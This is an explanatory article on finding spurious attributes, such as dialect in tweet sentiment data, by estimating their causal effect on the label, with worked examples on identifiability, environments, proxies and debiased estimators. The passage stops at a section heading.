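# Identifying spurious attributes without labels by estimating their causal effect on the outcome

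## What a spurious attribute is and which labels are missing

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. It uses whatever properties help with the prediction, which can include one that is associated with the label in the training data but has no influence on it. Researchers call such a property a spurious attribute. A classifier that relies on one predicts well only while the association holds. Many remedies exist for spurious attributes that someone has already identified. When no one has, one way to find them is to estimate how much changing an attribute would change the label. A strong association with an estimated effect near zero indicates that the attribute is spurious.

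A common test case is a classifier for the mood of tweets. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) trained a model to identify tweets that resemble African-American English (AAE), using the demographics of the places where people posted. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) took tweets from the earlier paper's corpus that contained a happy or sad emoji, deleted the emoji, and had a classifier predict from the remaining words which kind each tweet had contained. They kept only tweets that the dialect model assigned to AAE or Standard American English (SAE) with a probability above 80%, and they used dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. Both the mood and dialect labels therefore come from automatic rules.

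Several later papers share a training set that is deliberately unbalanced. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) reports that of its 100,000 tweets, 40% are happy and in AAE, 10% happy and in SAE, 10% sad and in AAE, and 40% sad and in SAE. A program that predicted sentiment from dialect alone would get 80% of such tweets right. It would get 50% right on a test set with equal shares of all four kinds, and 20% on one with the opposite skew.

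Trained classifiers are less crude than that, but they err in the same direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) raised the share of AAE among the happy tweets from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered it among the sad ones to match. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84, while the gap between the dialects in the true positive rate (the share of tweets of a given mood that the classifier gets right) grew from 0.19 to 0.45. Elazar and Goldberg also found higher accuracy on skewed tweets (79.5%) than on balanced ones (67.4%). These gains are misleading because mood had not become easier to read from the words. Presumably the test tweets had the same skew, so dialect helped the classifier predict their mood.

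(The gap of 0.19 at perfect balance is a warning against blaming the whole gap on the skew. The classifier sat on top of DeepMoji, a network that its makers had trained on 1.2 billion other tweets, and it may have brought associations along from there.)

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, ran a cleaner test by keeping a balanced test set fixed and changing only the training mix, from 20% to 80% AAE among the happy tweets. With ordinary training, both the accuracy and the gap between dialects varied greatly with the mix. They then changed the proportion of happy to sad tweets, with the dialects spread evenly over both moods. Their fairness score, on which 1 means no gap, stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90 for every method they tried, so the large changes in the first test came from the pairing of dialect with mood.

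A classifier can use dialect even when the words alone are enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for the simple case of a linear classifier trained to maximize its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose the words alone classify every training tweet correctly, and dialect happens to agree with the label among the few tweets nearest to the boundary. Putting a little weight on dialect then moves those tweets further from the boundary. This increases the margin, so the trained classifier uses dialect.

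They also define the usual measure of how strong an association is. Tweets in which attribute and label agree (happy AAE, sad SAE) form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group, where the association breaks and where one expects the classifier to do badly. The predictive correlation κ is the share of examples in the majority group:

κ = P(Y = A) = majority / (majority + minority)

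Here Y is the label and A is the attribute, both coded 0 or 1 so that they agree more often than they differ. A κ of 0.5 means they have no association, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The lopsided tweet set has κ = 0.8.

### Effect and association

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, built a method called AutoACER on the distinction between correlating with a label and causing it. They use "attribute" to mean a property with a value for each example, such as dialect, with A = 1 for AAE and A = 0 for SAE. An attribute is causal if changing it changes the label or the label's probability. For tweets, whether the writer is complaining is plausibly a causal attribute. A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the training data, but changing it does not change the label.

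"Changing" has a technical meaning here. An intervention, written do(A = 1), sets the attribute from outside: take every tweet, whoever wrote it, put it into AAE, and count how many are happy. Observing A = 1 is a different operation. It means picking out the tweets that were in AAE already, and those may differ from the others in a dozen ways. The average causal effect compares two interventions over the whole population:

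TE = E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)]

With Y = 1 for happy and Y = 0 for sad, each term is a probability, so the effect lies between −1 and 1. Kumar and colleagues expect dialect to have zero effect, reasoning that changing an author's race should not change the tweet's sentiment, but they have no true value to check this against. The effect may not be zero, because the label is really an emoji. If the two groups used the same emoji for different moods, dialect could affect the label without affecting mood.

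An attribute can affect the outcome even if its average effect is zero. In MNIST34, another dataset from the same work, each image shows a handwritten 3 or 4 in one of two colours, and the label is 1 when exactly one of the two attributes, digit and colour, has the value 1. Changing the colour always flips the label, from 0 to 1 for one digit and from 1 to 0 for the other, so the average effect of colour is zero if the digits are equally common.

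Now compare the effect with what one can read off the tweets directly. Among AAE tweets 80% are happy, among SAE tweets 20%, a difference of 0.6, where the expected effect is zero. The usual source of such a discrepancy is a confounder, a variable that influences both the attribute and the label. Imagine that all the tweets came from the night of a championship final between two cities, that many people in the winning city write AAE, and that few in the losing one do. The city then influences dialect and mood, and the two move together though neither acts on the other. (In the benchmark the reason is more banal: researchers chose which tweets to keep.)

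If only dialect and mood are recorded, no number of tweets can settle whether the 0.6 is an effect, because two different processes could produce the same data. In the first, a coin toss determines the city of each tweet, the city determines the dialect, and the mood follows the city four times in five. In the second, the coin toss determines the dialect, and the mood follows the dialect four times in five. Both processes produce the same 40, 10, 10 and 40%, the same κ and the same difference. In the first, half the tweets would be happy whether all of them were put into AAE or all into SAE, so the effect is 0. In the second, 80% would be happy if all were in AAE and 20% if all were in SAE, so the effect is 0.6.

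Ranking the attributes by strength of association does not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Syn-Text, whose sentences combine three attributes. Names of fruits or flowers are a causal attribute, words of blame or praise are a confounder that also affects the label, and genres such as horror or comedy are a spurious attribute that matches the confounder with probability κ. The probabilities they chose give fruit-or-flower an effect of 0.29 on the label and genre an effect of zero. The same probabilities imply that the association for genre, measured like the happy-minus-sad difference, is 0.69 × (2κ − 1), or about 0.41 at κ = 0.8 and 0.68 at κ = 0.99. For fruit-or-flower it is 0.29, so at high κ the attribute with no effect has a much stronger association.

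*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses the word "spurious" differently. It defines a spurious correlation as any pair of label and attribute value for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). Under this definition, complaining would count as spurious. *UNMASK* also makes a useful distinction between the associations present in the training data and the ones a trained model relies on, which may be only some of them.

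### Which labels are missing

"Without labels" can mean two quite different things in this field, and neither of them is that the examples lack the label Y.

In AutoACER's setting, each training example comes with an input, a label and the values of a list of attributes, but nobody has indicated which attributes are spurious. When the classifier is in use, it sees only the input. Kumar and colleagues motivate the method by pointing out that information about spurious attributes is typically unavailable. That is a fair description of information about which attributes are spurious, but the method still needs a value of every attribute for every training example, and some person or program has to supply those values. For the tweets, the dialect model supplied them, so they include any errors that model makes.

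Someone also has to guess which attributes to put on the list. In the tweet experiment, the list contains only the attribute that earlier researchers already suspected, so the method mostly tests that suspicion rather than discovering a spurious attribute. The MNIST34 experiment is closer to a search, with three candidates: digit, colour and rotation.

The other meaning of "without labels" is that the attributes themselves are unrecorded. UNMASK works in this setting and defines its attribute variable as "not necessarily observed". So does *SPELUNKA* (2026), which found water, ocean, trees and forest in the backgrounds of bird photographs without any labels for bird type or background. One can estimate an attribute's effect only after a method like these has produced the attribute and its values.

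Another confusing term is the group label, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines as the pair of an example's class and its value on the suspect attribute, for instance happy and AAE. Having group labels means that someone has already identified the suspect attribute and recorded its values. Papers that compare training methods therefore report which group labels each method uses. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, indicates whether a method uses them in the training data, the validation data (the examples set aside for choosing between models) or both. A method that needs group labels only for validation still depends on someone naming the attribute.

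### Methods that start from a known attribute

Most older remedies depend on these labels. Group DRO, still a standard baseline, splits the training data by label and spurious attribute, which makes four groups for the tweets, and optimises accuracy on the worst-performing group. In the 2026 table just mentioned, it reaches 90.6% on its worst group and 92.7% on average for Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, but only 69.0% and 89.9% for CivilComments, a set of online comments. Just Train Twice trains a classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong, so it needs group labels only for the validation examples.

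Counterfactual augmentation works on the inputs. For each training example, it adds a counterfactual example, a copy with the same label in which only one attribute has changed. Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite tweets this way, for example turning "we don't wanna neva end" into "We don't want it to ever end." If both versions have the same mood label, dialect no longer helps to predict mood. The aim is invariance, which means that the prediction should not change when the attribute does.

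Knowing the attribute helps. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, most of the corrected classifiers performed about equally well whatever the training mix. But correcting for the attribute can also reduce accuracy. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased linear traces of dialect from the classifier's internal representation, the gap on the most skewed tweets fell from 0.45 to 0.15, and accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

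But all of these methods require somebody to choose the attribute first. Group DRO needs it to form groups. Augmentation will run on any attribute, which is worse, because a wrong choice can harm the classifier. If complaints are rewritten as praise but keep the label "sad", the classifier learns to ignore the difference between complaint and praise, which it should use. Trying every possibility is also unattractive, since a list of ten attributes has 1,024 subsets that might be the spurious ones.

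Estimating effects is a way of supplying the choice. The work goes in this order:

1. Somebody draws up a list of candidate attributes and records a value of each for every training example.
2. For each candidate, one asks whether its effect is identifiable, meaning that the available kinds of data and the stated assumptions would fix it exactly, given unlimited data. That depends on which variables produce which, an account that researchers usually draw as a causal graph.
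3. One estimates the effect from the limited data at hand.
4. The estimate becomes a verdict. If it is near enough to zero, the attribute counts as spurious. (AutoACER drops the cut-off and keeps the number.)
5. Training penalises the classifier when a change in the attribute moves its prediction by more or less than the estimated effect on the label. For dialect, with an estimate of zero, the penalty applies whenever rewriting a tweet from one dialect into the other changes the predicted mood.

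## When the effect can be recovered from data

Whether an effect is identifiable depends largely on how the label was produced. A moderator labels a comment as toxic based only on the comment, whereas a tweet's author picks a happy emoji because of a mood that existed before the tweet. Kumar and colleagues drew three causal graphs for cases like these and proved that the effect is identifiable under two of them (Proposition 3.1). The effect is not identifiable under the third, in which a hidden variable causes both the attribute and the label.

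### Labels made from the input alone

In the simplest graph, the attribute A influences the input X, and the label Y depends only on X and chance. A hidden variable U may influence both A and the rest of the input, but it also affects Y only through X. Kumar and colleagues consider this graph common in practice because human annotators often see only the input.

Now suppose someone sets A from outside. Summing over everything that could happen gives

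P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_X Σ_U P(U) P(X | U, do(A)) P(Y | X)

The factor P(U) stays as it was, because setting an attribute does not change the attribute's causes. The last factor is P(Y | X) because, once one knows the input, A and U add nothing about the label. So U appears only in the first two factors, and summing those over U gives P(X | do(A)). That leaves

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_X P(Y | X) P(X | do(A))

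Nobody has to measure U, or even know what it is. But ordinary data do not contain P(X | do(A)), the distribution of inputs after the intervention. Kumar and colleagues assume access to it through counterfactual examples: a program rotates the images, or a language model rewrites the texts. To get the inputs under do(A = 1), one keeps every text that is already in AAE and rewrites all the others into AAE. (Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, develop a general theory that covers such mixtures of experimental and ordinary data.)

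In an invented example, annotators read 1,000 texts, half with words of praise and half with words of blame. They label a text positive with probability 0.9 if it has praise and 0.1 if it has blame, regardless of dialect. AAE makes up 90% of the praise texts and SAE makes up 90% of the blame texts, so there are 450 AAE texts with praise, 50 AAE with blame, 50 SAE with praise and 450 SAE with blame.

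About 410 of the 500 AAE texts (405 + 5) get a positive label, or 82%. About 90 of the 500 SAE texts (45 + 45) do, or 18%. The observed gap is 0.64.

If we rewrite all 1,000 texts in AAE, half still contain praise and half still contain blame, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Rewriting them all in SAE also gives 0.5, so the effect is 0.

AAE texts with blame get half the weight in the AAE calculation, but only 50 of the 1,000 real texts are of that kind. If dialect agreed with word choice 99% of the time, there would be 5. At 100% there would be none, and the data would not show how annotators respond to such texts. If q is the unknown probability of a positive label for AAE with blame, and r is the unknown probability for SAE with praise, the effect is then 0.4 + 0.5(q − r), which can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9. If annotators follow the words, q is 0.1, r is 0.9 and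 the effect is 0. If they follow the dialect, the two values swap and the effect is 0.8. This is a failure of overlap, and it gets worse with whole texts and images because hardly any input occurs twice.

The formula is also somewhat circular, because it requires P(Y | X), which is what a classifier tries to learn. A classifier that had learned it exactly would respond to dialect only as much as the annotators do, and would need no correction. Real classifiers make mistakes on the rare combinations, and if one of them supplies P(Y | X) for the rewritten texts, its mistakes enter the estimate. Paying annotators to label the rewritten texts avoids this by providing real labels for those combinations.

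Does the tweet dataset fit this graph? Kumar and colleagues think so, on the ground that a fixed rule derives the label from the tweet. That holds for the tweet as its author posted it. But the rule reads the emoji, and Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emoji from the input. The remaining words did not produce the label. Presumably the writer's mood produced both, in which case rewriting the words cannot show which emoji the writer would have chosen. CivilComments, on which Kumar and colleagues also tested their method, fits better, since people read the comments and rated their toxicity. (Even there the effect of an attribute like religion need not be zero. Raters who judge comments about Muslims more harshly create a real effect on the label.)

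### Every causal attribute recorded

In another of the graphs, some attributes influence the label directly, and the data include all of them. A hidden variable makes these causal attributes, C, correlate with the spurious ones, S, but has no arrow to the label. The label may also depend on an unrecorded core feature of the input, such as the shape in an image before rotation, if this feature is unrelated to the attributes.

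This time nobody has to rewrite anything. For a causal attribute,

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_S P(S | do(C)) P(Y | S, C) = Σ_S P(S) P(Y | S, C)

and for a spurious one,

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_C P(C | do(S)) P(Y | C, do(S)) = Σ_C P(C) P(Y | C, S)

Both lines describe the same procedure. It compares examples that differ in the attribute of interest but agree on all the others, then averages the comparisons, weighting each combination of the other attributes by its share of the whole population. It doesn't require knowing beforehand whether the attribute is causal or spurious, which is what it is meant to determine.

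MNIST34 follows this graph. Its label depends on digit and colour, and Kumar and colleagues rotated some images by 90 degrees so that rotation agrees with the label with probability κ. At κ = 0.9, the label is 1 for 90% of the images in one orientation and 10% in the other, a gap of 0.8. But images with the same digit and colour, such as red 3s, all have the same label whether or not they are rotated, so the adjusted effect of rotation is 0.

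If the digit is left off the list, colour is the only attribute left to adjust for. Among the red images, the label is again 1 for 90% of those in one position and 10% of those in the other, and the same is true among the green images. The gap therefore stays at 0.8, so omitting one causal attribute undoes the whole correction.

The derivation also assumes that the causal graph has no arrows between the causal and spurious attributes. It replaces P(S | do(C)) with P(S), which is valid only if the causal attributes do not influence the spurious ones, and P(C | do(S)) with P(C), which is valid only if the spurious attributes do not influence the causal ones.

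In practice, an arrow from a causal attribute to a spurious one does little to distort the estimated effect. Syn-Text, the synthetic dataset of short sentences, has such an arrow because words of praise or blame determine the genre. The formula still gives genre an effect of zero, since genre is unrelated to the label among sentences with praise and among sentences with blame.

Adjusting for other attributes can hide the effect of an attribute that works through one of them. Suppose a broken part affects the label of a product review only through complaints. It raises the chance that the review contains a complaint from 0.2 to 0.8, and a complaint raises the chance of a negative label from 0.1 to 0.9. Breakage then has a total effect of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. But adjusting for complaints compares reviews only within the group that complains and within the group that doesn't. Breakage makes no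 difference within either group, so the formula gives 0 and breakage looks spurious. A classifier that has access to the complaint may not need the breakage, but that is a reason to estimate the direct effect instead of the total effect, which is still 0.48.

### A hidden cause of both attribute and label

The remaining graph has an unrecorded variable with arrows to both the attribute and the label. Kumar and colleagues do not claim to identify the effect in this case. They prove that an earlier score by Mouli and Ribeiro, which relies on conditional independence, would wrongly indicate an arrow from the attribute to the label.

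Syn-Text shows how large the error can be, because Kumar and colleagues chose all its probabilities themselves. Fruit or flower and praise or blame are independent coin tosses. The probability that the label is 1 depends on the two together:

| | Blame | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Flower | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The genre has no effect on the outcome. In a share κ of the sentences, light genres (comedy, romance) appear with praise and dark genres (horror, crime) with blame. One version of the dataset records praise and blame. For the other, Kumar and colleagues removed them from the table before generating the sentences, so each sentence contains only fruit or flower words and genre words.

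Averaged over fruit and flower, the label is 1 with probability 0.845 for praise and 0.155 for blame, a difference of 0.69. A share κ of the sentences with a light genre had praise, against 1 − κ of those with a dark one. The probabilities of the label are therefore 0.845κ + 0.155(1 − κ) for light and 0.155κ + 0.845(1 − κ) for dark. Subtracting gives the association for genre mentioned earlier:

gap = 0.69 × (2κ − 1)

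Since the true effect is zero, the whole gap is bias. Kumar and colleagues do not give this formula, which follows from their probabilities, but it nearly reproduces the effects they report for genre. They used two estimators, a plain regression called Direct and a neural-network method called Riesz:

| κ | Calculated gap | Direct, praise and blame hidden | Riesz, praise and blame hidden | Riesz, praise and blame recorded |
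|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

With praise and blame hidden, both estimators stay within about 0.06 of the calculated gap, so they measure the association quite accurately, and more data would only make that measurement more accurate. The 0.15 in the last column is a different kind of error, because the effect is identifiable there but only about ten of the 1,000 sentences break the pattern at κ = 0.99.

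The fruit-or-flower attribute is unrelated to praise and blame, and its estimates stay close to the true 0.29 at every κ, even with the confounder hidden. But the calculated gap for genre passes 0.29 when κ reaches about 0.71. At κ = 0.8, the Riesz estimate is 0.42 for genre and 0.29 for fruit-or-flower, so any cut-off that keeps fruit-or-flower, the real cause, also keeps genre, the spurious attribute.

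A better estimator would not help on the same data, because a different process fits them equally well, as with dialect and mood. Here, the other process has no praise or blame, and a light genre itself raises the probability that the label is 1, from about 0.15 to 0.56 for fruit and from 0.44 to 0.85 for flower. The records would look the same as those at κ = 0.8 with praise and blame hidden, but the effect of genre would be 0.41. Rewriting the sentences, for example by swapping "horror" for "comedy", does not help either, because the label came partly from something that is not in the sentence.

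### Labels that cause the features

In all the graphs so far, the label comes last in the causal order, but often it comes first. For example, pneumonia causes cloudy patches on a chest scan. Suppose patients with pneumonia also go to a ward whose scanner prints a metal tag in the corner of the image. A program that detects pneumonia should use the patches and ignore the tag.

The patch and the tag cannot be distinguished by their effect on the label, because adding or erasing either one on a scan does not change whether the patient is ill. Both attributes have an effect of exactly zero, as does every other feature of the scan. A method that penalised reliance on every attribute with zero effect would therefore push the classifier to ignore the entire image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee in this case. They point to Zheng and Makar, who use the conditional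 independences implied by the causal graph to look for spurious attributes in such data.

This matters for the tweets too. If the emoji records the writer's mood, and the mood shaped the words, then the label (or something very close to it) came before the text. Editing a complaint out of the tweet afterwards would not change the writer's mood, so complaining has no effect on the label. It would be a causal attribute only if the label came from somebody who reads the complaint. The effect of dialect may well be zero too, as Kumar and colleagues expect, but since both effects would be zero, that result would not show that dialect is the attribute to ignore.

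### Several environments

Unlike the tag, the patches will still indicate pneumonia at another hospital. This suggests collecting data in several environments (batches that arose under different conditions) and checking which associations hold in all of them.

The bias formula shows why this can work even with a hidden confounder. When κ rises from 0.6 in one batch of Syn-Text to 0.9 in another, the gap for genre rises from 0.14 to 0.55, while the gap for fruit or flower stays at 0.29. Kumar and colleagues' estimates with Direct follow the same pattern, at 0.13 and 0.49 for genre and 0.30 and 0.31 for fruit or flower. They made these batches to test their method at different strengths of association, but comparing them would also show that genre is the attribute to distrust, because its gap changes.

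One has to know which example came from which batch, however. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that once someone has pooled the batches and lost track, the inputs and labels alone cannot settle which features are causal. Their example has two binary features, X1 and X2, and two processes:

- X1 causes the label, which matches it 75% of the time. The label then causes X2, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
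- X2 causes the label, which matches it 85% of the time. The label then causes X1, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same frequency for every combination of X1, X2 and the label under either process. X1 matches the label 75% of the time, and X2 matches it 85% of the time. Yet the effect of X1 on the label is 0.5 if X1 is the cause and 0 if X2 is the cause. If the environments are kept separate, the cause is easily identified as the feature that matches the label equally often in both.

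Lin and colleagues then built both processes out of images of handwritten digits, with X1 as the digit's shape and X2 as its colour. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.5% accuracy when shape was the cause and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the behaviour of a preliminary classifier, reached 67.2% and 17.8% in the same two cases. It effectively assumes that shape is the cause, so it does badly when colour is. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which aims for a classifier that is optimal in every environment at once, reached 66.4% and 84.7%, but it was given the environment labels.

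One need not have a ready-made division into environments. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, builds one from an extra variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. They prove that it finds the causal features if two conditions hold (along with some technical assumptions), and that it fails if either is missing:

1. Once one knows the causal features, Z adds nothing about the label.
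2. For every spurious feature, some division of the data by Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

So Z cannot be a direct cause or an effect of the label. It also cannot be derived from the inputs and labels, which is why EIIL goes wrong. Satellite images illustrate the first condition. Lin and colleagues trained land cover classifiers on images from outside Africa and tested them on African ones. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z, 62.5% with climate as Z, and 58.3% with ordinary training. They attributed the weaker result for climate to climate itself carrying information about land cover.

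The second condition is more likely to hold when Z contains more information. In one test, models learned to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN was not given the gender labels. When Z was a single other annotation, ZIN's worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven annotations, including age and eyeglasses, it was 67.3%. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

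How much the environments differ matters more than how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a number γ for how far the spurious features shift between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. In one version of the paper's model, the number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data needed. Even when γ is large, any spurious features that don't shift can still be mistaken for causal ones. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that a Bayesian method's uncertainty about which features are stable shrinks faster when the environments differ more.

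Zhou and colleagues identify a further obstacle, computation time. They construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. The result depends on that assumption, and because it concerns the worst case, it does not show that ordinary datasets are this difficult.

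Even a fully successful search for stable predictors yields a set of variables rather than an effect estimate. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables predicts the label stably exactly when it contains all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. A stable set can therefore include an irrelevant attribute, and only the smallest stable set consists of the direct causes alone. The result is also a problem for the chest scans, because the cloudy patches are an effect of pneumonia and a search for stable sets would discard them along with the tag.

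### A noisy record of the confounder

Sometimes the confounder was not measured but a proxy was, meaning a variable that reflects the confounder with errors. In *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026) point out that adjusting for the proxy as though it were the confounder generally leaves a bias, and they prove when that bias can be removed.

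In another invented example based on Syn-Text, κ = 0.8 and praise and blame are hidden, but someone kept a record of which sentences had praise. The record is right 80% of the time, regardless of genre and label. Without adjustment, the gap for genre is 0.41. Adjusting for the record without correcting its errors reduces the gap only to 0.30, which is still larger than the effect of fruit or flower.

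If we know that the record is correct 80% of the time, we can work backwards to the true counts. Suppose the record marks 680 of 1,000 sentences with a light genre as praise. If a is the true number with praise, then 0.8a + 0.2(1,000 − a) = 680, so a is 800. Of the 1,000 sentences, 707 have the label 1, and the record marks 547 of those as praise. The same equation gives a true number of 676. So the label is 1 for 676 of the 800 sentences with praise, or 84.5%, and for the other 31 of the 200 with blame, or 15.5%. Repeating this for the dark genres gives the same two percentages, so the effect of genre is 0.

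If the record were right only 50% of the time, it would mark 500 sentences as praise whatever a was, and the equation would have no unique solution. Vollmer and colleagues' general requirement for discrete variables is that the table of probabilities of each proxy value given each confounder value has linearly independent columns. For continuous variables, it is enough for the proxy to be a one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise of a suitable kind, such as normal noise. A proxy that depends on the square of the confounder fails because it cannot distinguish 2 from −2.

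The method depends heavily on knowing the error rate. If the record were right 80% of the time but one assumed 90%, the same calculation would give genre an effect of 0.23. The errors must also be unrelated to the attribute and the label given the confounder, so a praise detector that makes more mistakes on AAE than on SAE would be the wrong proxy for a study of dialect. Vollmer and colleagues also describe methods that can replace a known error rate with several proxies whose errors are independent of each other given the confounder.

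### Tests that certify a zero effect

We can show that an attribute is spurious by showing that its effect on the outcome is zero, without estimating the size of the effect. This can be possible even when there is a hidden confounder.

*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for identifying when an attribute has no effect on the label. The attribute has no effect if there is a helper variable that is associated with the attribute but not with the label, possibly after adjusting for other variables. Neither the helper nor the variables adjusted for may be effects of the attribute.

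Suppose the Syn-Text sentences came from two publishers that differed only in their share of light genres, 60% for one and 40% for the other. If genre had an effect of 0.41, as it would under the rival process, the publishers' shares of positive labels would differ by 0.2 × 0.41, or about 0.08. If the shares are equal, genre has no effect. Praise and blame remain hidden, but they don't bias this comparison because they are unrelated to the publisher.

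Other rules in the same paper find a set of variables to adjust for when there is an effect to estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that if none of their rules applies, it is impossible to determine from the independences among the recorded variables whether the effect is zero, so the correct answer is "cannot tell".

The proofs assume faithfulness, which means roughly that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, not because influences happen to cancel. MNIST34 violates this assumption when 3s and 4s are equally common, because colour has opposite effects on the two digits and these cancel. Applying the rules would then lead to the conclusion that colour has no effect.

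The proofs also assume that independence tests are always correct. In the publisher example, a test on 1,000 sentences would probably detect a difference of 0.08. If the publishers' shares of light genres were 52% and 48%, the difference would be less than 0.02, and a test that missed it would lead to the false conclusion that the effect is zero.

Liu and colleagues tried their method on tabular data, not text or images. They estimated that a job-training programme raised earnings by $855, compared with $886 in a randomised experiment. This is encouraging for estimating nonzero effects, but they did not test the rule for zero effects here or on their other real dataset, about smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, where earlier work had found a reduction of 200 to 250 grams. In their simulations, they measured accuracy by dividing the error by the true effect, which is impossible when the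 true effect is zero.

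## Estimating the effect from text and images

Adjusting for a few recorded attributes, such as digit and colour, is easy because many images share each combination. But hardly any two tweets have the same words, so adjusting for the whole text leaves almost nothing to compare. Estimators for text and images therefore either use a fitted model to fill in the missing comparison or compare examples that nearly match.

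### Fitting a model and switching the attribute

The simplest estimator that Kumar and colleagues use is the one called Direct. It estimates

TE = E_X[ E(Y | X, A = 1) − E(Y | X, A = 0) ]

in three steps:

1. Train a network g(X, A) to predict the label from the input and the recorded attribute.
2. For every example, compute the prediction twice, once with A set to 1 and once with A set to 0, leaving X as it is.
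3. Average the differences.

Any mistake in g goes straight into the estimate. Take the 1,000 invented texts from before, whose annotators respond to praise and blame and ignore dialect, and let X record only whether a text has praise or blame. Suppose the network predicts the two common combinations correctly, but its predictions for the rare ones lean towards what the dialect suggests:

| | Texts | True probability of a positive label | Prediction |
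|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, praise | 450 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AAE, blame | 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| SAE, praise | 50 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SAE, blame | 450 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Switching the dialect changes the prediction by 0.2 for both praise and blame, so Direct gives an effect of 0.2 where the true effect is 0. This error would barely show up in the usual checks, because the network is wrong about only 100 texts, which adds 0.004 to its mean squared error.

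### Using the model's mistakes to correct it

The mistakes do leave a trace in the data, because the network predicts a positive label for 30% of the AAE texts with blame and only 10% have one. Debiased estimators add these leftover errors back in, with a weight for each example:

α(X, A) = A / p(X) − (1 − A) / (1 − p(X))

Here p(X) is the propensity score, the probability that A = 1 given X. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, call α the Riesz representer, after a theorem which guarantees that such a function exists under mild conditions. Its defining property is that the average of α × g equals the average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), whatever g is. The corrected estimate is the average of

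g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) + α(X, A) × (Y − g(X, A))

In the example, 10% of the texts with blame are in AAE, so each of those gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Each SAE text with praise gets a weight of −10. The errors are −0.2 for the first kind and +0.2 for the second, so each kind contributes 50 × (−2) = −100. Dividing the total of −200 by 1,000 texts gives a correction of −0.2, which brings the estimate to 0.

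Now suppose the weights are also wrong, at 8 instead of 10. The correction is then −0.16, which leaves a bias of 0.04. This is 20% of the original error because the weights are 20% off. In general, the remaining bias is, apart from its sign, the average product of the errors in α and g. It is zero if either α or g is correct, and much smaller than either error if both errors are small.

The general name for this construction is double machine learning. It fits one model for the label and another for the weights or the propensity score, usually with cross-fitting, so that each example is scored by models that were not trained on it. If each model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, it is on the order of 0.1 at 10,000 examples, and the product of the two errors is on the order of 0.01. To match this, an estimator without the correction would need a label model with an error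 of about 0.01, which is hard to achieve with a neural network on text.

Computing α by estimating p(X) and then dividing by it is unstable when p(X) is close to 0 or 1. RieszNet avoids the division by training a network to output α directly. The network minimises the average of

α(X, A)² − 2 × (α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))

and Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the true α is what minimises it. The input and attribute first pass through shared layers. The network then splits into two heads, one for α and one for the label. The sharing has a justification in theory: for the purpose of the average effect, a model of the label needs no information about X and A beyond the value of α, so features that help to predict α deserve most of the network's attention. A third term in the training loss ties the heads together so that the correction averages to zero on the data, and the plain average difference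 is then already a corrected estimate.

Kumar and colleagues kept the shared layers and the two heads but left out the third term. They also left out the correction, because it made the estimates worse on Syn-Text, where they knew the true effect. The estimate they call Riesz is therefore the same average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) as Direct, computed with a network trained differently, and the guarantee about products of errors does not cover it.

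They do not explain why the correction did worse, but heavy weights are a plausible reason. If dialect agreed with word choice in 99% of the invented texts, the correction would depend on ten texts with a weight of 100 each, and changing the label of one would move the estimate by 0.1.

### Matching similar sentences

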